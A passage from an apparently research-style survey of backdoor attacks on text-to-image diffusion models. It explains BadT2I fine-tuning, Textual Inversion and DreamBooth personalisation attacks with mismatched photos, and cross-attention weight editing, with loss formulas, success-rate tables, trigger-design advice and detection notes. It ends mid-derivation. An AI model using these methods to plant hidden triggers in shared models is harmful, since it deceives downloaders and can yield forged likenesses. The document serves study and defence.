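# Backdoors planted in diffusion models by concept editing and light fine-tuning: methods, costs, side effects and detection

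## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt, and where a backdoor can sit

A text-to-image diffusion model is a set of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image remains. The best-known open example is Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download, and most research on backdoors in such models uses it. Most people and firms can't afford to train a model from scratch, so they download a finished one and often load small extra files that add a character or a drawing style.

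A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in such a model. The model still produces ordinary pictures from ordinary prompts, but when a prompt contains a particular word, phrase or character, called the trigger, it produces content that the attacker chose, called the target. In a harmless example that recurs in the research, "beautiful cat" produces a zebra while "cat" still produces a cat. One early method, from 2023, retrained the model's largest network on altered captions. Others need only a handful of images, a single calculation on a small part of the weights, or an add-on file of a few megabytes. Such small changes can be enough because of the path a prompt takes through the model.

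### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is based on the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Given the prompt "a photo of a cat", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), Stable Diffusion's tokenizer converts the text to lower case, applies byte-pair encoding (which gives frequent character sequences their own tokens) and pads the result to a fixed length. Each token has a number that identifies its row in a table of vectors, called token embeddings. At this stage, the vector for "cat" is the same in every prompt.

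Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match images with their captions. As the token vectors pass through the encoder's layers, each one takes in information from the words before it. The encoder still outputs one vector per token, but the vector for "cat" in "a beautiful cat" now differs from the vector for "cat" in "a photo of a cat". A trigger made of two everyday words depends on that difference. The encoder's whole output on a prompt $y$ is $c = \mathcal{T}(y)$.

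The picture takes shape in a compressed space. An image encoder $\mathcal{E}$ maps an image to a much smaller grid of numbers, its latent, and a decoder maps latents back to pixels. Rombach and colleagues made this move to save computation, since training the strongest diffusion models directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days. The network that does the main work, the denoiser, handles only latents. It is a U-Net in the earlier Stable Diffusion models and a transformer in some newer systems. During training, the developer takes a captioned image, computes its latent $z$, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion that depends on a time step $t$, and has the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ predict the noise from the mixture $z_t$, the step and the text embedding. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

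$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This formula does not depend on whether the caption is true, and every backdoor that relies on training exploits this. If the training data pairs the words "beautiful cat" with photographs of zebras, the loss falls as the denoiser learns to produce zebras for those words.

To generate an image, the software starts from a latent of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise, the software removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, commonly for a few dozen steps, before the decoder turns the final latent into pixels. At each step Stable Diffusion makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the gap between them by a guidance scale $s$:

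$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

Whatever a tampered word contributes to that gap, the scale multiplies, and it does so again at every step.

### Cross-attention, where text meets image

In the first Stable Diffusion models, text enters the denoiser through one kind of layer only. A cross-attention layer takes queries from the half-finished image and keys and values from the text:

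$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's internal representation of the noisy image, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The layer compares the query at each position in the image with the key of each token. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. Roughly, a word's key determines where in the picture it has an effect, and its value determines what the effect is.

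The keys and values are linear projections of the text embedding $c$, computed by multiplying it by the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. If the keys and values for "beautiful cat" equal those for "zebra", the rest of the denoiser cannot distinguish the two prompts, and it draws a zebra. An attacker can make them equal by changing $c$, through the text encoder or the token table, or by changing $W_K$ and $W_V$. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, compared the projections of several prompts with the resulting pictures and found that similar projections gave similar images. Everything the prompt conveys passes through the key and value matrices, which in Stable Diffusion 1.5 hold only about 19 million of the denoiser's 860 million weights, or 2.2%.

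*BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) sorts backdoor attacks by how deep in the model they act. The surface attack alters the tokenizer without changing any network weights, the shallow attack changes the text encoder, and the deep attack changes the image-generating network. Other attacks put the trigger in the starting noise instead of the prompt. These began with models that take no text, and this report covers them only briefly.

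### Why an adapter file is small

An add-on file can reach several of these places at once. The usual kind is a LoRA adapter, after the low-rank adaptation that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for large language models. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and learn only a correction to it, which they write as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k},\quad r \ll \min(d,k)$$

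Here $r$ is the rank. The correction has the same shape as the original matrix, but the file needs to hold only $A$ and $B$, which together contain $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a typical width of 4,096 and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that width, the adapter stores 65,536 numbers, 1/256 of the almost 16.8 million in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues reduced a checkpoint for the language model GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two types of attention matrix.

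*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapter files for image models are often 2 to 200 megabytes. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 million parameters in an ordinary adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a little over 1% of the denoiser's total. When generating images, users can set an adapter's strength, usually between 0 and 1, and load several adapters together. They can also add $BA$ into $W_0$ permanently, which leaves no separate file to inspect.

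A low-rank change can be enough for an attacker, because redirecting one vector to one new output takes only a rank-one correction. Leaving neighbouring vectors where they were is harder, and "cat" is a close neighbour of "beautiful cat".

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored model has to satisfy two conditions. Let $f$ be the clean model and $\hat f$ the altered one, both starting from the same noise. For a prompt $y$ with the trigger added, $\hat f$ should produce what $f$ would have produced with the target in the trigger's place:

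$$\hat f(y \oplus \text{trigger}) \approx f(y \oplus \text{target})$$

For a prompt without the trigger, the backdoored and clean models should produce approximately the same output, $\hat f(y) \approx f(y)$. This agreement, which is never exact, distinguishes a backdoor from plain damage. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers nine attacks, builds a single training objective from conditions like this one and shows that many published methods are special cases of it. It also classifies attacks by their target, which may be one fixed image, a patch stamped on every picture, an extra object, a replaced object or a change of style.

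An attacker using an adversarial prompt, unlike one planting a backdoor, searches for an input that makes an unmodified model misbehave. Struppek and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples, which arise at inference on a trained model, from poisoning attacks, which interfere with training. Running the same prompt through an untouched copy of the model can therefore tell an adversarial prompt from a backdoor, because only the adversarial effect will recur.

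Backdoors are harder to distinguish from ordinary bias. Struppek and colleagues built on an earlier finding that a single non-Latin letter in a prompt can bias the images an unmodified model generates. The model learned that response from its training data, whereas someone planting a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the result. But the distinction is less clear in an example from Vice and colleagues, of a company paying to have its branding appear whenever a prompt contains "burger", because the trigger is a common word and the effect is a strong, deliberate bias.

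A planted association is an attack if whoever planted it hides it from the people who use the model, regardless of the technique. Hobbyists also tie a rare word to new images when they teach a model to draw their own dog. Owners can plant a backdoor in their own model as a watermark, and Struppek and colleagues point out that their method can also make an encoder forget unwanted concepts.

### Who attacks whom

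Most of the research shares one threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker and the victim can do. The attacker alters the weights of an open model and publishes the result as if it were clean. The victim downloads it and writes the prompts. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's full structure and weights, which is reasonable for someone who redistributes it. The attacker has no control over what happens after publication, including any further training by the victim. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds a second case, in which the victim hires a dishonest outside firm to do the training.

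Lyu and colleagues object that this setup requires the victim to adopt an entire compromised model. In their version, the backdoor is in an adapter and the base model stays clean. Chen and colleagues describe this route as plausible because people choose adapters by preview images, descriptions and ratings. The sharing platforms in their study check the pictures and text that accompany a file but lack tools to scan its weights for hidden functions.

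The risk from a backdoor depends on who supplies the trigger. If victims write their own prompts, the backdoor fires only when they happen to type the right words, so a natural phrase such as "beautiful cat" works well as a trigger. Almost nobody would type a rare symbol or an invisible character by accident, so attacks that use one need another way to get it into the victim's prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest a malicious tool that offers to improve users' wording. Chen and colleagues also study a variant in which only the attacker knows the trigger, and uses it to obtain forbidden images from an adapter that seems innocent to everyone else. A success rate measured with the trigger already in the prompt doesn't show how often the trigger would get there.

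### Four measures

**Attack success rate** is the share of images from triggered prompts that a judge assigns to the target, but the judge varies between papers. Wang and colleagues generate 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a", followed by the trigger, and use an image classifier to check whether each one shows a zebra. Zhai and colleagues train a separate classifier for each type of backdoor. Lyu and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, and Lin and colleagues use both a classifier and GPT-4o. Struppek and colleagues doubted that one rate could capture the behaviour of an image generator, and instead measured how similar the embeddings of different triggered prompts are to each other.

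**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it for an older family of image generators. The calculation passes every image through the Inception network, an image classifier, and summarises each set's internal features by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The distance is

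$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike. When Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs, FID rose steadily as the disturbance increased. Backdoor papers usually generate images for 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and check whether the altered model scores worse than the clean one. Because FID describes a whole set of images, a backdoor can completely change what a word means to the model and barely affect the score if few captions contain that word.

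**CLIP score** measures how well a picture fits a text. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for judging captions. That version sets negative values to zero and multiplies the rest by 2.5, because the observed cosines ran only from about 0 to 0.4. Backdoor papers tend to give the cosine times 100. They use it to check that a triggered image matches the target's description and that an image from an ordinary prompt matches that prompt.

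**LPIPS** estimates how different two individual images would look to a person. It comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which found that the internal activations of deep networks agree with human judgements of similarity better than older formulas do. According to *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, LPIPS runs both images through a classifier and scales each channel of the activations at several layers by a learned weight. It then measures the difference between the two sets of activations at every position, averages over positions and adds up the layers. Wang and colleagues give the clean and the altered model the same ordinary prompt and the same starting noise, so an unchanged model would score zero. LPIPS is therefore the most direct of the four tests for spillover, the unintended change that a backdoor causes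 in images from ordinary prompts, provided that the test prompts include words close to the trigger.

Absolute CLIP scores and FIDs are hard to compare between papers, so only the gap between the clean and the altered model within one paper means much. For the same unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wang and colleagues report a CLIP score of 26.33 and Lyu and colleagues report 33.12. Wang and colleagues give that model an FID of 16.16, while Zhai and colleagues report 12.97 for the clean version 1.4.

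### BadT2I, the method that later work set out to replace

In 2023, soon after Struppek and colleagues had planted backdoors in the text encoder alone, Zhai and colleagues introduced BadT2I, which plants the backdoor in the denoiser. The method fine-tunes the entire denoiser on image-text pairs, some of which carry the trigger. The backdoor can put a patch in the corner of the picture, replace an object or add a style.

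The object version shows the mechanism best. To turn dogs into cats, Zhai and colleagues took photographs of cats, changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. A frozen copy of the clean denoiser, $\hat\epsilon$, served as teacher. Given a noisy cat photograph $z^{\text{cat}}_t$ and the altered caption, the student had to predict the noise that the teacher predicted from the true caption:

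$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{cat}}_t, t, c_{\text{trigger + dog}}) - \hat\epsilon(z^{\text{cat}}_t, t, c_{\text{cat}})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

On its own, such training would pull the rest of the model along. A second term, the regularisation loss, therefore used dog photographs with their correct captions and penalised any departure from the teacher:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{dog}}_t, t, c_{\text{dog}}) - \hat\epsilon(z^{\text{dog}}_t, t, c_{\text{dog}})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

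The training minimised a weighted sum of the two. In Zhai and colleagues' tests with the corner patch, models trained with the regularisation term always had a better FID than models trained on poisoned data without it.

Zhai and colleagues measured little damage to ordinary output. Across eight backdoors, FID stayed between 12.75 and 13.44, against 12.97 for the clean model. Success rates varied more. The corner patches appeared in 88.5% to 98.8% of triggered images, but a dog became a cat in only 65.8%, a motorbike became a bicycle in 73%, and the three styles appeared in 60% to 76%. The dog-to-cat backdoor also turned a triggered "puppy" into a kitten, although "puppy" had not occurred in the training captions. When the trigger was the phrase "I love diffusion", plain training made the patch appear even for prompts with only some of those words. To stop this, Zhai and colleagues had to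 add such partial phrases to the regularisation examples.

Zhai and colleagues called BadT2I lightweight, which is true relative to training a model from scratch. The patch backdoor took 2,000 training steps, or under two hours on four A100 data-centre GPUs, and the object and style backdoors took 8,000 steps. Within about a year, BadT2I had become the resource-intensive baseline. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for needing large amounts of data and time, and Lyu and colleagues make the same criticism of BadT2I specifically. The criticism is only partly fair about data, since the object version used 500 image-text pairs. It is accurate about computation, because the method adjusts all 860 million weights of the denoiser by gradient descent, and later researchers who re-ran it reported long running times. The success rates they reported differ. The attack also produces a complete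 model of several gigabytes, which a victim has to install in place of the original.

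## Personalisation with mismatched images: Textual Inversion and DreamBooth

By the time BadT2I appeared, hobbyists already had a much lighter way to teach Stable Diffusion something new. Two personalisation methods from 2022, Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, had made it popular to link a word to a few photographs of one subject, such as the user's own dog, and then ask for that dog on a beach or in an oil painting. Someone planting a backdoor wants the same kind of link between words and pictures, and neither method checks that the pictures match the words. The two methods store the link in different parts of the model, which explains most of the differences between their backdoors.

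### Textual Inversion adds a word

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced Textual Inversion in *An Image is Worth One Word*. The method adds a made-up word, $S_*$, to the tokenizer's dictionary and a matching row, $v$, to the table of token embeddings. Training changes only $v$.

The new row starts as a copy of the vector for an ordinary word that roughly describes the subject, such as "cat" or "sculpture". The software then takes one of three to five photographs, adds noise to its latent, puts the made-up word into a neutral caption such as "a photo of $S_*$" and has the denoiser predict the noise. The training procedure traces the error back through the denoiser and the text encoder, leaves both as they are, and adjusts only the new row. After a few thousand repetitions the row approaches

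$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \mathcal{T}(y(v)))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $y(v)$ is the caption with $v$ in the place of the made-up word. This is the model's ordinary training loss, except that the weights are now fixed and a single input vector is free to move.

Gal and colleagues found that a single vector could capture quite specific objects. However, the vector can only produce what the frozen denoiser can already generate, so the result is a close variation on the subject, not a copy. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method's advantage is size, with a file of about 30 kilobytes for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with more than five gigabytes for a model fine-tuned with DreamBooth. Users download the file and add the word to their own model's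 dictionary.

### DreamBooth retrains the denoiser on words it already has

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) captioned every photograph of a dog "a [V] dog" and fine-tuned the denoiser until that caption produced the dog in the photographs. [V] stands for a rare token from the existing dictionary, rather than a newly added word, and "dog" is the class noun, which names the kind of thing the subject is. The class noun lets the model reuse what it has already learned about how dogs sit, run and look from behind, so three to five photographs are enough.

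Training on so few pictures has a side effect that Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. Because "dog" occurs in every caption, the model slowly loses the ability to draw other dogs. Their remedy is to have the original model draw a stock of ordinary dogs before training begins, and to mix these in with the caption "a dog". If one leaves out the weights for individual time steps, the loss becomes

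$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{[V] dog}})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', c_{\text{dog}})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $z'$ is the latent of one of the model's own dogs and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, the prior-preservation loss. It serves the same purpose as the regularisation term in BadT2I.

Ruiz and colleagues also reported findings about benign use that help to explain the attack. Ordinary English words such as "unique" or "special" worked poorly as identifiers, because training had to remove their existing meaning before it could attach a new one. Using the wrong class noun lengthened training, increased language drift and made the results worse. A backdoor that ties "[V] car" to photographs of a dog deliberately uses the wrong class noun.

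DreamBooth is the stronger method for honest users. In a user study by Ruiz and colleagues with Stable Diffusion, 68% of answers favoured DreamBooth for fidelity to the subject and 22% favoured Textual Inversion. For fidelity to the prompt, 81% favoured DreamBooth and 12% favoured Textual Inversion. However, Textual Inversion is the stronger method for planting a backdoor.

### The same procedure with the wrong photographs

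Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues turned both methods into attacks by changing only the photographs (*Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, 2023, published at AAAI in 2024). An honest user pairs "[V] dog" with pictures of a dog. In their illustration, the attacker pairs it with pictures of a pink backpack, and the finished model draws the backpack when asked for "[V] dog". They used public implementations of the two methods with the default settings and four to six pictures of one object. They write that one picture may be enough, but they didn't test this.

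Huang and colleagues emphasise precision most. BadT2I turns a dog into an arbitrary cat, whereas personalisation is designed to reproduce one particular object or person, and a picture of a particular politician can do more harm than a picture of "a person". In one of their demonstrations, the phrase "young people" produced the face of a former US president.

They call the Textual Inversion attack a "nouveau-token" (new-token) backdoor and the DreamBooth attack a "legacy-token" (existing-token) backdoor.

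**New-token backdoors.** To make "beautiful car" trigger images of a particular chow chow, the attacker adds the phrase to the tokenizer's dictionary as a single entry. When the two words are adjacent in a prompt, the tokenizer returns the new entry's number instead of splitting them. The trained vector for that entry passes through the unchanged text encoder to the unchanged denoiser, which draws a chow chow as it would for any other description of one. Textual Inversion changes only the new entry's vector, although Huang and colleagues loosely describe this as training the text encoder.

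"Beautiful" and "car" on their own still map to their original embedding rows. For any prompt without the trigger, the denoiser receives exactly the same text conditioning as in the clean model, so the same starting noise gives the same picture. Unlike most two-word triggers, this one doesn't depend on how the encoder combines neighbouring words, because the encoder never receives the two words separately.

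However, the backdoor exists only where the altered dictionary and its extra row are installed. A victim who combines the attacker's denoiser with the original tokenizer and text encoder has a clean model. The trigger must also match exactly, so "beautiful red car" should produce an ordinary red car because the two trigger words are no longer adjacent.

**Existing-token backdoors.** DreamBooth builds its trigger from tokens already in the dictionary. The vectors for "[V] car" therefore already affect the denoiser, and one of them stands for "car". Training then teaches the denoiser to draw a dog from a text embedding that still closely resembles that of an ordinary car. Huang and colleagues argue that the phrase ends up near both meanings, so the model sometimes draws the target and sometimes an ordinary member of the class. Which one appears depends on the random starting noise. The backdoor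 is in the denoiser's weights, so it works with an unaltered dictionary, and inspecting the dictionary won't reveal it.

This explanation assumes that the old meaning of "car" largely survives the training. The study's results only partly support this, because the DreamBooth attack also badly damaged the model's images of unrelated things. In another team's study, *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), images attached to the existing word "cat" also appeared when the prompt asked for a dog. Training that changes how the denoiser responds to an existing word tends to change how it responds to related words too.

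### How often the target appeared

The main experiment used two triggers, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", and five target objects. Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor for each combination, once with Textual Inversion and once with DreamBooth, then generated 100 images from "a photo of a [V] car" or "a photo of a [V] fridge". They used CLIP to classify each image as closer to the class named in the trigger or to the target's class. The success rate is the share of images classified as the target.

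| Method and trigger | Backpack | Can | Clock | Berry bowl | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion, "[V] car" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Textual Inversion, "[V] fridge" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DreamBooth, "[V] car" | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Textual Inversion almost never failed. DreamBooth's success rate ranged from 0.44 to 1.00, and nearly all of its failures came from the trigger "[V] car", which averaged 0.76. The other trigger, "[V] fridge", averaged 0.97, close to Textual Inversion. The idea of two competing meanings therefore fits the results for "[V] car" better than those for "[V] fridge". Perhaps "car" is more firmly established in Stable Diffusion because photographs of cars are so common, but the experiment doesn't test this. Each rate also comes from only 100 images,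 so chance alone can move a rate near 0.5 by about ten percentage points in either direction.

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues extended the test to 15 target objects, including a candle, a sneaker and a toy duck. Textual Inversion averaged 99.3% over both triggers, with a lowest single result of 93%. The DreamBooth figures in the same table average about 92%. The existing-token attack usually worked in these tests too, but it was much less dependable with one of the two triggers.

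Huang and colleagues compare their 99.3% with 69.4% for BadT2I, which they treat as the best earlier attack. The 69.4% equals the average of Zhai and colleagues' two object-replacement results, which came from different objects, a different trigger and a different classifier. The comparison makes it likely that the new attack is stronger, but it can't show by how much. Lin and colleagues later re-ran both personalisation attacks on a single task. Both scored lower than in the original study, but Textual Inversion still scored well above DreamBooth.

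The DreamBooth figures may also understate the method's potential. Huang and colleagues describe their trigger as the literal characters "[V]", which the tokenizer splits into a bracket, a letter and another bracket. Ruiz and colleagues meant [V] only as a placeholder for a rare token. They warned that strings the tokenizer splits into single characters share the weakness of ordinary English words, because the model already has strong associations with each character. Huang and colleagues' description of the experiment also doesn't mention the prior-preservation loss. The range of 0.44 to 1.00 therefore applies to this set-up, and a different DreamBooth configuration might give other numbers.

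### What the classifier could not see

The measure of success in these tests was lenient. CLIP chose between two classes, so an image counted as a success if it looked more like a backpack than a fridge. Even a distorted image that resembled neither was assigned to one of the two. This matters little for Textual Inversion, which leaves the denoiser intact, so image quality doesn't drop. It matters more for DreamBooth, because the attack damages the denoiser and some of the images counted as successes may be poor.

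More seriously, the test doesn't measure what Huang and colleagues consider the attack's main attraction, which is that it can reproduce a specific subject, such as one particular dog. They used CLIP only to check whether the picture showed a dog. Their example images do resemble the training photographs, but the study doesn't measure how closely. The user study by Ruiz and colleagues suggests that the ranking might change if likeness were measured, since participants found that DreamBooth reproduced individual subjects much better than Textual Inversion. An attacker who wanted a recognisable person, and not just any person, might therefore face a trade-off that the published success rates don't show.

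Every success rate in the study also comes from one short prompt template. Huang and colleagues show that triggers work in longer prompts, such as a request for an oil painting or for a "[V] fridge" on a river, but only through sample pictures. All the experiments use Stable Diffusion's design, with a CLIP text encoder and a U-Net. They call the work preliminary and say their observations may not cover every scenario.

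### Diluting the photographs

Another test varied how many of the six training images showed the target, a dog. The clean model generated the rest, which were ordinary cars for the trigger "[V] car". All six images had the same caption, which included the trigger.

| Dog pictures out of six | Textual Inversion, "[V] car" | Textual Inversion, "[V] fridge" | DreamBooth, "[V] car" | DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" |
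|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The attack failed completely with every method when only one or two of the six pictures showed dogs. The loss is an average over all the pictures, so when most of them show cars, the best single vector for Textual Inversion is one that produces cars. In three of the four columns, the success rate rose steeply once three pictures showed dogs. The exception was DreamBooth with "[V] car", where a single ordinary car among five dogs cut the rate from 0.77 to 0.15 because the car picture and the word's old meaning reinforced each other.

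A stranger who slipped one or two unrelated pictures into a hobbyist's collection of six would achieve almost nothing. But the test doesn't show that a small share of poisoned data is harmless in general, because its ordinary pictures had the trigger in their captions and so directly counteracted the attack. In BadT2I, the ordinary photographs had captions without the trigger, so they preserved the normal meaning of "dog" without affecting the trigger.

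### Single-token and multi-token triggers

Huang and colleagues also compared kinds of trigger for the Textual Inversion attack. They first tied the invented word "[V]", on its own, to a particular drinks can. "[V]" and "[V] can" both produced that can, and the plain words "can" and "car" kept their meanings. But "[V] car" produced a car with the surface pattern of the can. An invented word behaves like any other word in a sentence, so its content mixes with that of the words around it, and an odd-looking car could reveal the backdoor.

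A trigger of several words avoids this, because the whole phrase is one dictionary entry. After training on "[V] dog", the full phrase produced the can, while "dog", "can" and "[V] can" behaved normally. Although "[V] can" contains half of the trigger, the tokenizer maps only the complete phrase to the new row. BadT2I needed extra training examples to prevent partial phrases from triggering its patch.

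The phrase can also consist of everyday words. "Beautiful car" produced a dog, while "beautiful", "car" and "dog" kept their usual meanings. "Beautiful teapot" produced a vase, and a three-word trigger, "small nice cat", produced a toy duck. Huang and colleagues prefer such phrases because nothing in the prompt looks unusual. They imagine an artist who downloads a backdoored model and teaches it to draw the artist's own pet as "[V] dog". The artist then asks for "[V] dog" on a "beautiful lawn" without knowing that "beautiful lawn" is a trigger.

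The evidence that the attack works with everyday phrases is weaker than the evidence for the attack as a whole. All the measured success rates are for "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", which almost nobody would type by accident, and everyday phrases appear only in example pictures. This gap probably matters little for Textual Inversion, because both kinds of trigger become one new row in the embedding table and the denoiser doesn't receive the spelling. The spelling should matter for DreamBooth, given what Ruiz and colleagues found about ordinary English words.

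To use a backdoor as a watermark, Huang and colleagues suggest putting a company's own name in the trigger and using cars with its logo as the target. An everyday phrase that makes the model produce a dog instead of a car wouldn't identify the owner.

### A trigger written down in the dictionary

The new-token attack is clean because it adds its trigger to the dictionary as a new token, but this also makes the trigger easy to expose, since the entry is readable text. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a victim with access to the files could test the new entries, but consider this difficult in practice because a dictionary holds tens of thousands of tokens and the victim doesn't know which are new.

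Finding the trigger phrase is usually easier than Huang and colleagues suggest. Altered versions of Stable Diffusion descend from a public model whose dictionary anyone can download, and comparing the two dictionaries shows what somebody has added. An entry such as "beautiful car" also looks out of place in a list of single words and pieces of words. An added entry doesn't prove bad intent, since honest Textual Inversion leaves one too, but it gives the user the exact phrase to try. The difficulty remains for people who use a model through a website and never see its files, because they would have to guess the phrase.

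### Later personalisation methods

Huang and colleagues listed several newer personalisation methods, including LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion, but tested only the two older ones. The closest later repeat is by Lyu and colleagues, who hid a backdoor in LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL and used the personalisation attack as one of their baselines. No published study appears to have repeated the attack on tuning-free personalisation, in which the user supplies a reference picture when generating an image. The original attack doesn't carry over directly, because this kind of personalisation has no training step in which to swap the photographs.

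Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, object that the earlier work used personalisation only as a shortcut and ignored how developers combine a text encoder and a denoiser from different makers. In such a model, a new-token backdoor would come with the tokenizer and its text encoder, and an existing-token backdoor with the denoiser. Jiang and colleagues split their backdoor between the text encoder and the denoiser. The altered encoder converts the trigger into a special embedding, and only the altered denoiser responds to that embedding, so either part behaves normally when paired with a clean version of the other.

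Wu and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the original one, put a backdoor inside the small Textual Inversion file itself, with a protective aim. Suppose that somebody publishes a new word for the Eiffel Tower and doesn't want people to use it for fake pictures of the tower on fire. During training, the publisher pairs ordinary captions with real photographs $x$, and captions that also contain a forbidden phrase $y_i^{tr}$ with unrelated images $x_i$:

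$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\left[\,\ell\big(f(\mathcal{T}(y)), x\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(\mathcal{T}(y \oplus y_i^{tr})), x_i\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the image generator, $\ell$ is the usual training loss and $N$ is the number of forbidden phrases. After training, the new word works normally unless the prompt also contains "on fire", which makes the model produce an irrelevant image. The trigger is an ordinary phrase that was already in the dictionary, rather than the new entry itself as in the attack of Huang and colleagues, so a list of new entries would not reveal it. The method has limited capacity because one vector has to hold the tower and all the forbidden combinations, which compete for room.

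*PersGuard* (2025) plants the protective backdoor one step earlier, in the base model, to make it harder to personalise that model with someone else's pictures.

All these variants require training, either to fine-tune the denoiser or to learn a new word vector, and Wang and colleagues criticised the personalisation attacks for this. Their method uses Textual Inversion only to convert a target picture into a vector when words can't easily describe it. It then writes the link between trigger and target directly into the cross-attention weights and adds nothing to the dictionary.

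## Rewriting the cross-attention weights directly

Personalisation attacks train a word vector or a denoiser on pictures, but an attacker who can describe the target in words needs neither pictures nor training. Because keys and values are linear projections of the text embedding, the attacker can use a formula to calculate new projection weights that give "beautiful cat" the keys and values of "zebra". Researchers first derived the formula to correct assumptions built into image models, and Wang and colleagues turned it into an attack with few changes.

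### TIME and UCE, the benign originals

Stable Diffusion draws red roses for "a pack of roses", although the prompt mentions no colour. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, a method that changes such defaults. The user supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". The unmodified text encoder turns both into vectors. TIME pairs each source token with the same token in the destination prompt and discards "blue", which has no match in the source prompt. This loses little, because the encoder has already mixed "blue" into the vector for "roses", the word that follows it.

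Let $c_i$ be the vector of a source token and $c_i^*$ the vector of its partner. In a layer with the value matrix $W$, the partner's value is $Wc_i^*$. TIME looks for a new matrix $W'$ that gives the source token that value:

$$\min_{W'}\; \sum_i \lVert W'c_i - Wc_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W'-W\rVert_F^2$$

The last term adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets how strongly it holds the matrix in place. Since the whole expression is quadratic in $W'$, setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation with exactly one solution:

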